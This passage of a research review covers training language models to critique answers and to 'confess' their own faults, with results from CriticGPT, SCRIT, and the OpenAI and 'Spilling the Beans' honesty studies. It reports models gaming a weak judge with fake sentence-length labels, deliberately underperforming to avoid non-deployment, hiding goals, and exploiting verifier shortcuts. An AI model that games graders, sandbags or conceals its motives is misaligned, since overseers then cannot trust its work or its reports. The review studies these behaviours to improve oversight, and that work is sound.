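The gain on the model's own solutions is small. In *RealCritic*, the same model's first answers to these questions averaged 64.0%, so even after SCRIT, the model might have scored slightly higher by keeping its first answers. One explanation is that the solutions in SCRIT's training data came from seven other models. It is also harder for a model to find mistakes that come from its own gaps in knowledge.

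*Critique-GRPO* trains the model that answers on both its first attempts and the revisions it makes after a critique. On eight reasoning tasks, this method outperformed methods that used only a numerical score. GPT-4o writes the critiques and isn't trained, so these gains don't show whether a model can learn to criticise.

### Confessions

All the methods so far reward a critic for finding fault. A model that has broken its instructions may already be able to identify the fault but have an incentive to hide it. In 2025, OpenAI began training models to follow their answer with a "confession" that lists what the answer should have done and whether it did. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the answer.

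*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) explains why training models to confess might work even with a judge that can be fooled. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of deceiving the grader. Training then favours the trick. If a false confession that hides the trick also deceives the judge half the time, training favours a true confession as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. A true confession is easy to support because the model can point to the trick.

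One test used writing tasks that required sentences of exact lengths, with a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to label its sentences "(12)" or "(18)" whatever their real length, and the judge became worse at noticing failures. The same judge graded the model's confessions about whether it had followed the instructions, but their accuracy at reporting failures still rose to nearly 100%. The confessions were also accurate when the model had followed the instructions, so it wasn't simply confessing to everything.

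In one example, the model's reasoning had already acknowledged that its counts might not be exact, so its confession could rest partly on knowing that it hadn't counted, without a fresh check of the sentences. This explanation would fit the method's failures, since models are less likely to confess when they were confused than when they broke a rule on purpose. A model that mistakes 1,505,629 for the right total has nothing to confess, even though a self-critique would be most useful in that case.

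Barak and colleagues report other failures. In one test, models were told that they wouldn't be deployed if they scored above 50%, and some answered wrongly on purpose. After training, the models often admitted the wrong answers in their confessions but not the motive. A confession covers only what the model is asked about, so it can miss a problem nobody anticipated. In many tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor did worse with the confession than with the model's written reasoning.

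Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried to teach honesty through simple factual questions. They trained models to state factual errors and then admit them when asked. The models also became more likely to admit to hidden goals, which they had not been trained to confess. In the paper's 2026 conference version, questioning the trained models identified such goals with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0 for the original model. This transfer suggests that the training mainly made the models more willing to report what they already represented.

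Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that the training made models commit more factual errors on similar questions, presumably because half of the training examples contained one. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in a separate set of weights that is switched off while the model answers, so training the reporter can't change the answers.

A model that readily confesses can also confess falsely, just as a model asked for flaws can invent them. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about traits they had not been trained to have. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four of these traits, including self-promotion and making up citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's confessions may have been true, since a model can make up citations without being trained to.

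### New problems and new kinds of error

Training a critic on outcomes could teach it a check it couldn't do before, improve one it could already do, or teach it better surface cues. Any of the three could raise its scores on the same kind of test. Surface cues are more likely to fail when the errors differ from those in training, so tests on new material are more informative.

Critique-RL's 7B critic raised accuracy on SVAMP, a set of easy word problems not used in training, from 80.3% to 89.7%. On TheoremQA, which has harder questions, accuracy rose only from 19.4% to 21.4%, about the same gain as with a critic rewarded for revisions alone. Training SCRIT only on mathematics raised its science score on mixed solutions from 52.8% to 61.4%. But most of the gain came from one of the three science sets, and accuracy fell slightly on GPQA, the hardest.

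These tests change the questions but may not change the kinds of errors. CriticGPT is a more direct test because it learned mostly from bugs that people had planted and was then tested on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. It found more of these natural bugs, and made fewer false claims, than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. This is hard to explain if CriticGPT had learned only to recognise tampering. However, a human rater had already caught each of the natural bugs.

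McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique found a serious fault 24% of the time. Without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. The two rates are not fully comparable. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, although a critic is supposed to pick out faulty answers, and a persuasive critique could lower a rating by itself.

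Training on planted errors doesn't always generalize. In the SCRIT study, training on bugs that the model had planted itself lowered its average accuracy at correcting solutions from 53.0% to 49.0%. Those bugs were mostly simple arithmetic slips and mixed-up variables. The reviewers who trained CriticGPT had deliberately made their bugs hard for an existing critic to find, which may explain why CriticGPT's training generalized when training on the self-planted bugs did not.

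Comparing models of different sizes hints at whether training gives a model a new ability to check work or strengthens one it already has. Two facts about SCRIT suggest that it strengthens an existing ability. After SCRIT training, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 29.9 at finding and correcting first errors, while a 72-billion-parameter model without that training scored 37.8. The model also writes its own training critiques, so the method can't teach it much that it doesn't already know. For CriticGPT, however, McAleese and colleagues estimated that matching its catch rate on planted bugs without the special training would take about 30 times as much pretraining. This is a large effect, though the estimate is a rough extrapolation based on the kind of bug CriticGPT was trained to find.

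A more informative experiment would leave whole types of error out of training. For instance, researchers could train a critic on sums with a stray carry and test it on sums with two digits swapped. A critic that had learned to redo the addition should catch both types of error, while one that had learned to suspect repeated digits, or digits that are one too high, should miss most of the swaps. The researchers would also need to give the model step-by-step instructions before training to see whether it could already do the check.

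Another test is to train a second model on the critic's verdicts. If the critic relies on a cue, that model can learn to produce the cue without improving its answers, and the critic's accuracy should fall. The review *Checking the Checkers* reports that learned verifiers lose accuracy as the model they grade changes, and that shortcuts become more common with longer reinforcement learning. A verifier's accuracy on a fixed test only roughly predicted the results of training with it. In one case, a judge that worked through a checklist trained better models than specialised reward models did, even though it was less accurate. Shao and colleagues dealt with the loss of accuracy by retraining their verifier on each new round of proofs. However, the evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and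 most of the tasks were mathematical.
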